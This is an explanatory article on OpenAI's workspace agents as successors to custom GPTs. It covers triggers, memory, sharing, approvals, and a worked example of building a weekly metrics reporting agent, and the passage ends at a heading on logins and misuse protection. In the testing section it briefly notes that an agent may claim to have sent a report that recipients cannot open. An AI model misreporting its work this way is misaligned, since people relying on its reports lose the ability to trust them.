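# ChatGPT workspace agents as the successor to custom GPTs

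## What custom GPTs were and what OpenAI announced in April 2026

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT set up for one purpose, such as explaining the rules of a board game or helping support staff answer customers. Its builder writes instructions, adds files and picks tools, and other people can then chat with it. OpenAI introduced custom GPTs (GPTs for short) in November 2023. On April 22, 2026, it introduced workspace agents, which it called "an evolution of GPTs". These agents carry out work in several steps on OpenAI's servers, and members of an organization can share them. OpenAI uses "workspace" to mean an organization's ChatGPT account, including its members and settings.

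Custom GPTs are nearing the end of their life, so everyone who depends on one has to decide what should replace it. Workspace agents look like the natural successor from OpenAI's description, but the two products overlap only in part. Whether an agent can replace a given GPT depends on what that GPT contains and who uses it.

### What a custom GPT contains

*GPTs in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help article, lists six elements that a builder can combine. Among them, instructions set the GPT's behavior, tone, goals and boundaries. Conversation starters are sample prompts that users see when they open the GPT. Knowledge consists of uploaded files that the GPT consults when it answers. OpenAI's training site, the OpenAI Academy, recommends uploading company policies, procedures and lists of common questions. Capabilities are ChatGPT's own tools, such as web search, image generation or data analysis,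 which the builder switches on or off.

The remaining elements, apps and custom actions, link a GPT to outside services. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* defines an app as a ready-made connection between ChatGPT and a service people already use, such as Google Drive or Slack. A custom action is a connection that the GPT's builder defines to an outside API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPTs* (2023), suggested using custom actions to reach a database of travel listings or a user's email inbox, or to handle orders in an online shop.

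A GPT can use apps or custom actions, but not both at the same time. Suppose a builder wants a GPT to read documents through the Google Drive app and look up orders in the company's own system. No app exists for that system, so the order lookup needs a custom action, which rules out the Google Drive app. The builder must then either define the Google Drive connection by hand as well or give up one of the two functions.

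Custom actions also limited which models a GPT could use. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, until January 30, 2026, a GPT with custom actions could run only on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 Instant. On that date OpenAI added GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking, but still excluded its Pro and o-series reasoning models.

Building a GPT requires no programming, though a custom action needs an API to connect to. The builder describes the GPT in conversation or fills in the fields of an editor, tries it in a preview and saves it. Builders cannot read other people's conversations with their GPTs. But when a GPT uses an app or an API, ChatGPT may send the relevant parts of the user's input to that outside service, sometimes after asking for approval. OpenAI does not audit or control what the service does with them.

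### What people built

In July 2023 OpenAI added Custom Instructions, a setting for a few standing preferences, and users asked for more control. Many heavy users kept lists of carefully worded prompts and pasted them into ChatGPT by hand, and OpenAI presented GPTs as a way to avoid this. Nine days after the launch, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) wrote in *Exploring GPTs* that GPTs first seemed to him little more than "ChatGPT in a trench coat", a wrapper around the standard model with some prewritten prompts. After using them more, he began to think they offered something beyond that because of the way their features combined.

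That judgment still helps in sorting GPTs. Some are a saved prompt with a name. Others depend on files or a connection to another system, so they have more parts to rebuild elsewhere.

OpenAI named Amgen, Bain and Square as early corporate users of internal GPTs, for jobs such as writing marketing material in the company's style, helping support staff answer customer questions and onboarding new software engineers. It gave no figures on how well these GPTs worked. An organization could restrict an internal GPT to its own members, and its administrators could decide whether staff could use GPTs from outside the organization.

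The GPT Store was a public directory where anyone could look for other people's GPTs. OpenAI had planned to open it in November 2023 but opened it in January 2024. By then, users had created more than 3 million GPTs in two months, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI launches GPT Store to let users share custom chatbots* (2024) attributes the same figure to the company. The figure includes all GPTs created, regardless of how much they were used.

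The first GPTs that OpenAI featured in the store included one from AllTrails that recommended hiking trails, one from Consensus that searched 200 million academic papers and combined the results, a programming tutor from Khan Academy, and one from Canva that designed presentations and social media posts. To list a GPT in the store, a builder had to make it public and verify a name or website. OpenAI used both human and automated review to check submissions. Customers on the Team plan, which OpenAI announced the same day, got a private section of the store for their own organization's GPTs.

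By early 2024, members of organizations were sharing GPTs among themselves, and members of the public were using GPTs that individuals or companies had published. The workspace agents OpenAI announced in 2026 were only for organizations.

### What a custom GPT does not do

A custom GPT only responds when somebody sends it a message. A team that wants a sales summary every Friday can build a GPT that writes a good one, but a person has to open it every Friday and ask.

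OpenAI also states that GPTs do not use saved memory, custom instructions or previous conversations, and that "each conversation starts fresh". If a user corrects a GPT's wording on Monday, the GPT will not apply the correction in a new conversation on Tuesday unless the builder adds it to the instructions. On the web version of ChatGPT, a user can type @ and a GPT's name in the middle of an ordinary conversation, and the GPT can then use what that conversation already contains. This saves some copying, but the GPT still has no memory of its own.

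A GPT can use a custom action to change data in another system or start a process there, and OpenAI recommended custom actions for those purposes. GPTs are limited in when they work and what they retain.

In its 2023 launch announcement for GPTs, OpenAI wrote that users would eventually be able to let GPTs "take on real tasks in the real world". It noted that researchers often called such systems "agents" and said it wanted to move toward them in small steps because the technical and safety work required care.

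### The announcement of April 22, 2026

In April 2026, two and a half years after launching custom GPTs, OpenAI announced workspace agents. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a team builds once, uses together in ChatGPT or Slack, and improves over time. They run in the cloud, so they can keep working when their users are away. They can write and run code, use connected apps and remember earlier work. A builder can set an agent to run on a schedule and can require it to ask permission before a sensitive step such as sending an email. With these features, OpenAI set out to remove both of the main limits of custom GPTs.

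The technology underneath is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which writes and runs code to complete a task and whose cloud system also runs workspace agents. In its product descriptions OpenAI still presents Codex as a tool for software development. Most of the examples in the announcement, however, came from office work:

- a reviewer that compares employees' software requests with the company's approved tools and files tickets with the IT department
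- a reporter that pulls figures every Friday, draws charts and sends the team a written summary
- an agent that researches and scores potential customers, drafts emails to them and updates the sales records
- one that collects product feedback from Slack, support channels and public forums and turns it into a ranked list of tickets
- one that checks suppliers for sanctions exposure, financial health and damage to their reputation

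OpenAI said that its own teams had built these, and that its accountants also had an agent that prepared parts of the month-end close, including journal entries and balance sheet reconciliations. These tasks follow a fixed procedure and involve several systems. A GPT could have helped with single steps at most, and a person would have had to carry the results from one step to the next.

A builder can also give an agent skills. OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* defines a skill as a reusable workflow for a specific task, made up of instructions and, where useful, examples and code. OpenAI had released skills to Enterprise and Edu customers as a beta only in March 2026, so they were new to most people who had built GPTs.

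The research preview, OpenAI's term for an early release, was open to the Business, Enterprise, Edu and Teachers plans. It excluded the personal plans (Free, Go, Plus and Pro), although people on all of them could use GPTs. A tutor with a popular GPT and a Plus subscription, for example, could not turn it into a workspace agent. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* identified the agents' design for teams rather than individuals as the big change from GPTs.

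OpenAI released workspace agents to Business and Enterprise workspaces over several weeks. It left them off by default, so an Enterprise administrator had to enable them first. Enterprise customers who manage their own encryption keys had to wait until May 7.

### What OpenAI said about existing GPTs

The most important part of the announcement for people who already had GPTs was a short editor's note. OpenAI wrote that GPTs would remain available while teams tested workspace agents with their own work, and added, "Soon, we'll make it easy to convert GPTs into workspace agents." It gave no date for the conversion tool and did not require anyone to use it. However, it committed to keeping GPTs available only during the testing period.

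The press read the note in different ways. The Decoder reported that GPTs would stay for now and that OpenAI was working on a conversion tool, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI subscribers get new ‘workspace agents’ to automate complex tasks across teams* (2026) gave much the same account. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils workspace agents, a successor to custom GPTs for enterprises* (2026) went further, reporting that OpenAI would phase out custom GPTs for organizations at an undetermined date and require Business, Enterprise, Edu and Teachers customers to update theirs to workspace agents. The site's sources at OpenAI said individuals could keep their GPTs for the foreseeable future.

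The reports of a compulsory move and an exemption for individuals come from VentureBeat, which attributed the requirement to OpenAI but quoted no statement of it. OpenAI's announcement contains no such statement either. OpenAI said in April that GPTs would stay for the time being and that converting them would soon be easy. The word "successor" is also VentureBeat's, while OpenAI wrote "evolution", which leaves open whether GPTs will survive.

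OpenAI had commercial reasons to sell agents to businesses that spring. VentureBeat placed the launch in a series that included AgentKit, a set of tools for developers who build agents (October 2025), and Frontier, a system large companies use to manage them (February 2026). Workspace agents let people who do not program build agents too. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that OpenAI had become a "fast follower" of its rival Anthropic in the enterprise market and now had to prove that its agents were "the real deal". His opinion fits the announcement, which addressed employers and offered nothing to the hobbyists and small publishers of the GPT Store.

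Plugins, the product that would matter most to GPT owners, were already available in Codex. They had arrived there on March 26, 2026, four weeks before workspace agents, and OpenAI did not mention them in the April announcement. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes a plugin as an installable package that can contain skills, connected apps or both. An app on its own provides the link to a service such as Slack, and a plugin can add instructions for a particular job that uses the link. These plugins are different from the ones OpenAI ran as a beta in 2023, which led to custom actions.

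Workspace agents became generally available to Business, Enterprise and Edu customers on May 22, 2026. In September, OpenAI announced that it would retire custom GPTs and replace them with plugins.

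## How a workspace agent runs, compared with a custom GPT

A run is one execution of a workspace agent, from the trigger that starts it to the result it delivers. The closest equivalent in a custom GPT is a single exchange, in which a user sends a message and the GPT consults its instructions and files, perhaps calls an outside service, and replies in the same chat. A run can include many more steps, and nobody has to watch them.

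### One run from trigger to result

OpenAI's *Build Hour*, a recorded demonstration from spring 2026, showed an agent named Slate that handles employees' software requests. The presenter asked for Screen Studio, a screen-recording program, in a Slack channel. The message triggered the agent, and a notice in Slack showed that the agent had received the request and was working on it.

An agent works from the material its builder has made available. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists instructions, attached files, connected apps, memory if the builder has turned it on, and, in Slack, the context of the channel. Slate also had a skill in which the procurement team described how it evaluates requests. OpenAI does not explain in what order the agent loads this material, or whether it reads everything at the start or only what it needs.

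Slate then used its tools to research Screen Studio and compare the request with company policy and a list of approved software, which also showed how heavily employees used each program. The list was a Google Sheet in the demonstration, but the version OpenAI uses internally gets the data from a software management system through a custom connection using MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. Tool calls are among the better documented parts of a run, because OpenAI's compliance logs record when an agent requests a call, when the call finishes and how the agent obtained its login.

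According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, an agent by default stops and asks a person for approval before a write action (a step that changes something in another service, such as filing a ticket). Builders can relax this rule for some apps in the agent's settings.

Slate replied in Slack that the request needed a review by the IT department, because an approved tool would have met the need but had no licenses available. It gave its reasons and the sources it had checked. It also created a task for the IT department in Jira, a ticketing system. The presenter showed this result from an earlier run of the same request, since a run takes longer than a chatbot's reply.

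After a run, the builder can open the agent's activity page and read a trace, a step-by-step record of what the agent did. Traces matter because an agent may not take the same steps every time. Conventional automation follows the same steps until somebody changes its logic, whereas OpenAI's *Workspace agents* (2026) describes agents as "more probabilistic". The model interprets the request and chooses its steps within the limits the builder sets. Two similar requests to Slate could therefore lead to different searches, and only the trace would show why the answers differed.

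### The part Codex plays

Workspace agents run on Codex, so an agent can write a short program during a run, for example to combine two tables of sales figures and draw a chart. A GPT with data analysis switched on can also run code, but only while answering a message.

VentureBeat inferred from OpenAI's description that each run is in effect a Codex cloud session. In its account, the Friday reporting agent starts a session with the right tools attached, runs code to fetch and transform the data, and saves what it has learned for the following week. This reading is reasonable, and one of OpenAI's presenters said in the *Build Hour* recording that the agents have the same harness as Codex, meaning the software around the model that runs its tools and keeps track of its work.

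OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* describes that harness in more detail, but for a different product, a service for developers. The harness manages the context the model sees, uses tools and coordinates subagents (helper agents that take on parts of a task). It works with environments where agents can handle files, run code and save intermediate results. Workspace agents probably work in much the same way.

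OpenAI's descriptions of workspace agents leave it less clear whether each run gets its own cloud environment. In September 2026, OpenAI told Enterprise customers that each task in Codex Cloud, its service for coding tasks, is isolated from the others. If the same applies to workspace agents, two colleagues who run the same agent at the same time cannot overwrite each other's temporary files. Because this is unconfirmed, a builder should save anything important to the agent's memory or to a connected app.

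### What can start a run

A custom GPT runs when someone messages it in ChatGPT. A workspace agent can start from a chat, on a schedule, from a Slack channel or through an API call from other software. How the agent starts determines whose login it can use and where the result can go.

A workspace member can start an agent in chat by opening it from the Agents page and typing a request, or by typing @ and the agent's name in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation. Of the ways to trigger an agent, this is the most like using a custom GPT. Because a person is present, the agent can prompt them to log in to an app or approve a step. Codex users can also use a plugin to run agents they have access to.

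**Schedule.** The user chooses how often the agent runs and can add instructions for scheduled runs. OpenAI's *Building workspace agents in ChatGPT to complete repeatable, end-to-end work* (2026) describes an agent that prepares salespeople for meetings. At 4 p.m. each weekday, it reads the next weekday's appointments, looks up notes on the customers, searches for company news, saves a brief for each meeting and emails a summary.

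A scheduled run uses the published version of the agent, so unpublished changes don't affect it. The agent runs as the person who created the schedule, so if ten salespeople want briefs for their own meetings, each has to connect a calendar and an email account and create a separate schedule.

A schedule can start the agent at 4 p.m. without a person, but the agent can finish unattended only if its settings allow it. Saving a brief and sending an email are both write actions that may need approval, and nobody may be around to give it. OpenAI advises users to check the first run for approval requests and failed actions before they rely on the email.

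**Slack.** The builder connects the agent to a channel and gives it a handle that people use to mention it. The agent can respond to every message or only to those that mention its handle. Responding to every message suits a channel meant for one kind of request, such as Slate's. In a general discussion channel, it would start runs on messages that nobody meant for the agent.

Since May 28, 2026, an agent can also answer relevant follow-up messages in a thread after somebody has mentioned it once. The builder can instead require a mention each time. Unlike in ChatGPT, every app the agent uses in Slack must have a shared login, because Slack cannot pause a run while each person signs in.

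Other software can start an agent through an API when something happens outside ChatGPT, such as a customer filling in a form or a support system receiving an urgent ticket. The software sends text to the agent's trigger address, along with an access token that proves it has permission. OpenAI puts the request in a queue, and the agent carries it out later.

In June 2026, software that called a workspace agent through the API received a code confirming that OpenAI had accepted the request, but no run ID or answer. OpenAI told developers in *Trigger a Workspace Agent from the API* (2026) to look for the result where the agent was supposed to write it.

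By August, the API had begun returning a link to the ChatGPT conversation in which the agent was working, according to OpenAI's *Trigger workspace agent runs*. Developers who opted into a beta feature also received a run ID, which their software could use to check whether the run was waiting to start, in progress, suspended (waiting for an outside action or tool), completed or failed. They still could not get the agent's answer through the API.

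A program can therefore find out that a run has finished, but not what the agent concluded. This makes the API trigger unsuitable for a website that sends a customer's complaint to an agent and has to show the reply on the same page. OpenAI recommends another approach when the caller needs an immediate answer. The trigger does suit a complaint that should become a ticket, because the agent can write the ticket itself. The instructions or the message must name the destination, since a run started through the API has no current chat or Slack channel to reply to.

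Two optional settings help with related or repeated events. A conversation key lets several calls continue the same conversation, so an agent can treat five emails in one thread as a single case. An idempotency key identifies one event, so the agent does not handle it twice if the software resends the request after a network failure. The trigger may still need testing in each workspace. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Workspace Agents API trigger consistently returns HTTP 409*, a Business customer described an agent that worked normally in ChatGPT but failed whenever it was started through the API.

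### What stays after a run

Builders can attach files to an agent, much as they can upload knowledge to a GPT, and these files are the same for everyone who uses the agent. The agent also has a separate memory, which has no equivalent in GPTs. This memory is a folder that persists between runs, where the agent can save notes, drafts and finished work. A user can tell the agent to remember something, such as which recurring meetings to skip, and the agent can also save things without being asked.

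A workspace agent keeps a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT, but in Slack it keeps one memory per channel, shared by everyone in that channel. Memories do not carry over between ChatGPT and Slack.

In ChatGPT, what an agent remembers from one user doesn't carry over to others, which qualifies OpenAI's claim in its April announcement that agents get better as teams use them. If a salesperson tells the meeting agent that briefs should begin with the customer's open complaints, the agent can remember this for that salesperson, but colleagues will still get briefs in the old format. For everybody to benefit, an editor has to change the agent's instructions or its skill, as with a GPT. In a Slack channel, a single correction can affect the whole team, whether it is right or mistaken.

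OpenAI's memory rules cover runs in ChatGPT and Slack, but its security overview does not specify which memory a run uses when other software starts it through the API. A team that needs such runs to build on one another can have the agent keep records in a shared document. Anything an agent saves in an outside service, such as a brief in SharePoint or a task in Jira, stays there regardless of the agent's memory.

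Users can view their own memories on an agent's page in ChatGPT, and administrators can see the agent's memory files in the admin console. For Enterprise and Edu customers, OpenAI's logs record when an agent reads, writes or deletes a memory.

### Sharing a GPT and sharing an agent

The Decoder singled out workspace agents' design for teams, but many teams already used GPTs as shared templates, as OpenAI's presenters acknowledged in the *Build Hour* recording.

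Colleagues could also work on a GPT together. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* describes three levels of permission, which let colleagues chat with a GPT, view its settings or edit it. If the owner leaves the organization, the GPT passes to a workspace owner. At first, only the owner of a workspace agent could edit it, but OpenAI later added a permission that lets colleagues change the shared draft and publish new versions.

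Colleagues who share a GPT use the same setup but have separate conversations with it. With an agent in Slack, one person can make a request in the channel, another can add a correction in the thread, and both can see the answer. Anything the agent saves from the exchange stays in the channel's memory.

A team can also share one login through an agent. In OpenAI's sales example, the agent uses one SharePoint account for every run, and anyone who can run the agent can use the SharePoint actions the builder has enabled. A GPT's custom action could already use one stored key for all users, but agents extend this sharing to ready-made apps.

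Much of this doesn't apply if people use an agent only in ChatGPT and connect their own accounts. Each person then has their own logins, memory and schedules, and the agent is much like a shared GPT. The main differences are that it can remember earlier work and run without a new message. A team that wants to share one assistant and its memory has to put the agent in a Slack channel.

### Customer feedback, sorted both ways

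The Product Feedback Router, one of OpenAI's April examples, turns product feedback into ranked tickets and writes weekly summaries. VentureBeat described a demonstration in the Slack channel #user-insights, where the agent answered a question about recent mobile app feedback with a summary, organized by theme, that drew on several sources.

A GPT can do the main part of this job. Suppose a product team receives 200 comments a week. A product manager builds a GPT with instructions for sorting comments into bugs, feature requests and complaints, and uploads a list of who is responsible for each part of the product. Every Friday, the manager collects the comments, pastes them into a chat and asks for a ranked list with a suggested owner for each item.

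The manager then checks the list and enters the tickets in the company's ticketing system, though a custom action could file them instead. The following Friday, the GPT has no record of the earlier list. If 15 customers report a fault the team already knows about, the GPT will present it as new unless the manager supplies last week's tickets or a custom action looks them up.

With a workspace agent, the team could put the same sorting rules in a skill and connect the agent to Slack and the ticketing system. OpenAI's announcement does not give the Router's settings, but the OpenAI Academy outlines a similar agent for product feedback:

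1. Somebody submits a feedback form in Slack, which starts the run.
2. The agent reviews the feedback, groups related items and summarizes the main themes.
3. It suggests who should follow up on each item, and escalates those with high priority.
4. It drafts tickets and waits for approval before submitting them.

The agent could also write the weekly summary on a schedule. It could compare new comments with notes from earlier runs and recognize the fault that 15 customers have reported again. The product manager would no longer collect comments or copy tickets, but would still review the drafts.

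The split between memories could cause trouble even here. If the manager schedules the weekly summary in ChatGPT, the agent saves its notes in the manager's memory. When a colleague asks about the same feedback in Slack, the agent cannot use those notes. The Academy's outline includes a summary document among the agent's tools, which would solve the problem if both runs could read it.

The agent's advantage is in collecting comments, tracking them and delivering the results. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on how accurately the Router sorts feedback, so it offers no basis for expecting better categories than a well-instructed GPT would produce. A GPT is enough for a team that sorts one batch of comments every few months, and an agent would mostly add setup. If a team sorts comments from several sources every week, the agent does work that people using a GPT would have to do themselves.

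The table compares the two products as OpenAI designed them. Individual GPTs and agents may use only some of these features.

| | Custom GPT | Workspace agent |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A message in ChatGPT | A message in ChatGPT, a schedule, a Slack post or an API call |
| Where it works | Inside a chat | In the cloud, including while users are away |
| What guides it | Instructions and uploaded knowledge | Instructions, files and skills |
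| Outside services | Apps or custom actions, but not both at once | Apps and custom MCP connections |
| Code | Through the data analysis tool, while answering a message | Through Codex, at any point in a run |
| Memory | None between conversations | Optional; one per user in ChatGPT and one per channel in Slack |
| Where the result goes | The chat, or another system through a custom action | ChatGPT, Slack or a connected app, such as a document, email or ticket |
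| Who can use it | The maker, colleagues or the public, depending on sharing settings | Members of the workspace with access |
| Who can edit it | The owner and colleagues with permission | Only the owner at first; later also colleagues with permission |

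## Setting up an agent, from description to publication

To build an agent, a team member describes a job to ChatGPT, corrects the plan ChatGPT drafts, tests the result and publishes it. The Weekly Metrics Reporter, the Friday reporting agent from OpenAI's April announcement, is simple enough to follow through every stage. OpenAI only outlined it briefly, so the description, plan, tests and figures here are invented for illustration, as is the company, which sells booking software.

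### What an administrator does first

In an Enterprise workspace, nobody can build an agent until an administrator turns the feature on. OpenAI splits access into four permissions that administrators can give to different roles: running agents, building them, publishing them to the workspace directory, and publishing agents that use a shared login. An administrator could let everyone at the booking company run agents but only a few analysts build them.

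In March 2026, OpenAI combined its Google file apps into a single Google Drive app and left the new actions off by default in Enterprise and Edu workspaces. The Weekly Metrics Reporter reads a spreadsheet and creates a document, so an administrator may have to enable both actions.

OpenAI's checklist for administrators also covers permission to use skills and access to custom MCP connections. If an agent will work in Slack, somebody has to approve the ChatGPT Agents app there. A Slack administrator may also need to let builders manage user groups so that they can create a handle for the agent.

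Before starting, a builder should confirm that the workspace allows every action the agent needs. If it doesn't, a version with fewer actions may still work. In OpenAI's sales example, an agent that cannot write to SharePoint returns its brief in ChatGPT instead, and the reporter could do the same with its report.

### Describing the job

On the Agents page, the builder selects Create and then describes the job, picks a template or starts with a blank agent.

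Templates for finance, sales, marketing and other fields each come with skills and suggested tools. They suit a team that has a common task but has never written down how to do it. The builder still has to read a template closely, because its steps may not match the team's own.

A description works better when the team already has a procedure. A blank agent makes sense for someone who can paste in finished instructions and skills, perhaps from an existing GPT.

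OpenAI advises builders to describe the job, what a successful result looks like and any limits. Its training material divides an agent into an objective, a trigger, a process, tools and governance, which includes the point at which the agent should stop and ask somebody. An analyst at the booking company could cover all five like this (an illustration, not OpenAI's text):

> Create an agent that writes our weekly metrics report every Friday at 3 p.m. Use the Google Sheet "Weekly metrics", which has one row per week. Our weeks run from Friday to Thursday. Report sign-ups, cancellations, revenue and support tickets for the latest complete week. Show how each changed from the week before, and chart the last eight weeks. Summarize the two largest changes in up to 200 words. Don't suggest a cause unless the sheet's Notes column gives one. Save the report in the "Weekly reports" folder in Google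 Drive and email the link to the metrics team. If a figure is missing, write "not available". If the whole row is missing, email me instead of writing a report.

At launch, ChatGPT turned a builder's description into a plan. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI added guided setup, in which ChatGPT asks the builder questions to help create a useful agent more quickly. This should help people who start with a single line such as "make a weekly metrics report", though they still have to know the answers, such as which day the company's week ends.

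The same update let builders choose GPT-5.5 as the agent's model and set its reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. The reporter repeats a few simple calculations, so the analyst could start with a low setting and raise it only if the tests go badly.

### Correcting the plan

ChatGPT drafts a plan and lets the builder change it before it builds anything. The analyst's description should produce a plan much like this one:

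1. Start every Friday at 3 p.m.
2. Open "Weekly metrics" and find the row for the week that ended on Thursday. If there is no row, email the analyst and stop.
3. Read the four figures and mark any missing one as "not available".
4. Calculate the changes from the previous week and draw the eight-week charts.
5. Write a summary of up to 200 words about the two largest changes.
6. Save the report in the "Weekly reports" folder.
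7. Email the link to the metrics team.

Step 5 is too vague. If the agent compares absolute changes, revenue will nearly always show the largest one, even in a week when support tickets double, because revenue is in dollars and the other figures are counts. The analyst changes the step to "the two largest percentage changes". This takes a few seconds in the plan, but once the agent is running, somebody would first have to notice that the summaries always discuss revenue.

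The analyst then selects "Build this agent". ChatGPT writes the instructions and sets up the tools. The conversation stays open beside the agent's settings, so the analyst can edit a setting directly or ask ChatGPT to change it.

### Adding apps, skills and files

The reporter needs the Google Drive and Gmail apps. The analyst can switch off every action the reporter doesn't use, such as deleting files, and decides whose login each app uses and which steps need approval.

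Some of the procedure can go in a skill instead of the agent's instructions. Instructions are enough for a short procedure that only one agent uses, and keep everything in one place for review. A skill is better for a procedure that several agents share. Because skills follow an open standard, a team can also use them in other AI products.

The reporter's instructions should name the spreadsheet, the folder and the recipients. If the company also wants a monthly report, the layout and the method for calculating changes belong in a skill. The analyst can upload an old report and ask ChatGPT to build the skill around the report's sections.

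Files are best for reference material that rarely changes, such as the company's definition of a cancellation. The agent should read the weekly figures from the live spreadsheet, because an uploaded copy would be out of date by the following Friday.

OpenAI allows up to 512 MB per file and 10 GB per agent. An agent may slow down or perform worse as its files grow, and a very large collection can stop it from running. OpenAI recommends adding only the files the agent needs, splitting long documents and sorting large collections into folders.

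### Testing the draft

Preview runs the agent before publication and shows each step, including the files the agent opens and how it uses its skills. The builder can enter a test prompt or ask ChatGPT to run the test. OpenAI suggests testing both straightforward requests and ones that are ambiguous or lack context. In its one-page guide, OpenAI tells builders to check the agent's sources and assumptions as well as the quality of its output.

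A preview uses the builder's real accounts, so a test may save real documents and send real emails. The analyst should replace the team's email address with their own until the tests pass. Test runs may also use credits.

Three illustrative tests would cover a normal week, a missing figure and a vague question:

| Test prompt | Situation | The agent passes if |
|---|---|---|
| "Write the report for the week ending November 19, 2026." | The analyst has already written this report by hand. | All figures and changes match the analyst's report, and a colleague can open the document from the link. |
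| "Write the report for the week ending November 19, 2026, using the sheet 'Metrics test'." | The sheet is a copy with that week's cancellations left blank. | The report gives cancellations as "not available", with no percentage change, and the other three figures are still correct. |
| "How did we do last week?" | The analyst asks this on Wednesday, November 25. | The report covers November 13 to 19, the latest complete week, and states those dates. |

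The analyst should check the results where they are supposed to arrive, because an agent may say it has sent a report that nobody can read. OpenAI's sales example includes checks that the files exist, the email arrived and the links open for the recipient. OpenAI also suggests running the agent on a past meeting and comparing its brief with one a person wrote. The first test here makes the same kind of comparison for a past week.

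One successful test is weak evidence, because an agent can take different steps each time. The analyst should run the first test several times and check that the figures stay the same.

### Finding and repairing faults

Suppose the second test produces a report with zero cancellations because the agent treated a blank cell as a zero. Readers would think the company had an unusually good week. The analyst can add a sentence to the instructions: "A blank cell means the figure is unknown, not zero."

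A wrong figure takes more work to diagnose. Suppose sign-ups rose from 400 to 460, an increase of 15%, but the report gives 13%. The run's trace shows that the agent read both numbers correctly but divided the difference of 60 by 460 instead of 400. The analyst can put the correct formula in the skill, or have ChatGPT add a script that does the calculation the same way every time.

The same error in the report could have another cause. If the trace shows that the agent read the wrong row, the analyst needs to correct the instructions for finding the week. If the spreadsheet itself is wrong, changing the agent won't help.

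OpenAI recommends editing the instructions directly when a small, specific change will do. When the cause of a fault is unclear, the builder can discuss it with ChatGPT and ask it to explain its reasoning. The explanation may help find a gap in the instructions, but the trace is better evidence of what the agent did. After each repair, the analyst should rerun all three tests, since a new instruction can break a step that used to work.

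### Choosing who may use it

Selecting Create publishes the agent, and the owner then controls who can reach it in ChatGPT. OpenAI offers three general settings:

- "Private to me" suits a new agent or one that only its owner needs to run.
- A link opens the agent to anyone in the organization who has it. This is convenient for a team that already knows about the agent, but colleagues can pass the link on.
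- The workspace directory lets members find the agent by browsing. It suits agents that many departments need, such as one for software requests.

The owner can also invite particular people or, in some workspaces, a group. Group access follows membership, so someone who joins a finance group, for example, gets the agent automatically and loses access through that group when they leave it.

Anybody with permission to chat with an agent can also view its configuration, including its instructions and tools. GPTs in Enterprise and Edu workspaces had a separate permission level for viewing settings. Builders should therefore keep details that some users shouldn't know, such as the discount a salesperson may offer, out of an agent's instructions.

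The reporter can stay private at first, because its readers only need the finished document, which they can open from the email without access to the agent. If colleagues later want to request reports for other weeks, the analyst can invite them. A clear description helps if many people use the agent. OpenAI recommends stating what it does, when to use it, what to provide and what to expect back, along with one or two sample prompts.

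### Adding a schedule or a Slack channel

The reporter's time belongs in its schedule as well as in its description. Once the agent is live, the analyst opens its schedule settings, which newer versions of ChatGPT label Automations, and enters:

- Channel: ChatGPT
- Frequency: weekly, on Friday at 3 p.m.
- Additional instructions: "Write the report for the week that ended yesterday."

In this example, the finance team fills in the spreadsheet by noon on Friday, which leaves three hours for late figures. The analyst should watch the first scheduled run in case the agent stops for approval.

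Email is enough if the team only reads the report, but a Slack channel is useful if people want to ask questions about it, such as which earlier week had the most cancellations. To connect a channel, the owner adds the ChatGPT Agents app to it, connects Slack in the agent's settings, creates a handle and selects the channel. The owner can add instructions that apply only in that channel, for example to keep answers under 100 words. If the company moves the agent to a different Slack workspace, the owner has to set up its channels again.

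### Changing a published agent

Edits to a live agent stay in a draft until somebody selects Update. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about OpenAI’s new workspace agents* reported that improvements to a shared agent are immediately available to everyone who uses it, which is true of published updates but not of corrections the agent saves only to its memory.

The analyst can give editing rights to a colleague, who can then repair the reporter while the analyst is on vacation. Only the owner can set up channels or delete the agent. If two people edit at once, the second to save gets a conflict message and has to load the latest version, which replaces their draft. They should copy their unsaved changes first.

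Version history helps when an update goes wrong. Suppose the colleague adds a breakdown by country, and the next report leaves out support tickets. The analyst can preview the previous version in the history and republish it, and the next scheduled run will use that version. Republishing doesn't correct the report the team has already received, so the analyst still has to replace it and tell the readers. OpenAI doesn't specify whether republishing also restores the agent's earlier files or memory.

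For a larger change, such as a monthly report for the board, the analyst can duplicate the agent and edit the copy, so the weekly report is unaffected.

### How simple the setup is

OpenAI advertised building a powerful agent "in minutes", and its presenter in the *Build Hour* recording called getting started "quite simple". The recording supports the claim for a first draft. ChatGPT produced a plan from one prompt, then wrote the instructions and a skill while the audience watched. But the presenter added some of the apps by hand and, in both demonstrations, switched to a version prepared earlier. The prepared meeting agent had already gone through feedback and several previews.

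The announcement also quotes Ankur Bhatt, who works on AI engineering at the software company Rippling, as saying that a sales consultant there built, evaluated and improved an agent without an engineering team. This is good evidence that the work doesn't require programmers, although OpenAI chose the testimonial and Bhatt didn't say how long the work took. OpenAI's *Skill Lab* training treats an agent as a small project, teaching people to write an "Agent Requirements Doc" before they build a first version.

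ChatGPT does much of the writing and configuration, but it can't decide what counts as a cancellation or whether a report is good enough to send. It also can't give itself access to the company's systems. An administrator has to enable the apps and assign permissions, which may take far longer than building the agent if the company reviews each app first. If a system has no ready-made app, someone with technical skills also has to provide a custom MCP connection.

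The old GPT builder also used conversation, settings and a preview. Those steps were almost all of the work for a GPT that needed only instructions and a few files, and a Plus subscriber could do them without an administrator. Connecting a GPT to an internal system took technical work then too.

Agents need more testing than most GPTs did. When a GPT miscalculates a percentage, the person who asked can notice the mistake in the chat before passing it on. If its settings let it send email without approval, the Weekly Metrics Reporter could send the same mistake to the whole team.

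## Accounts, approvals and protection against misuse

An agent can read and change only what its logins give it access to, so the choice of login limits the damage from a mistake or an attack more reliably than the agent's instructions can. For each app, builders choose either an end-user account or an agent-owned account.

### Whose login the agent uses

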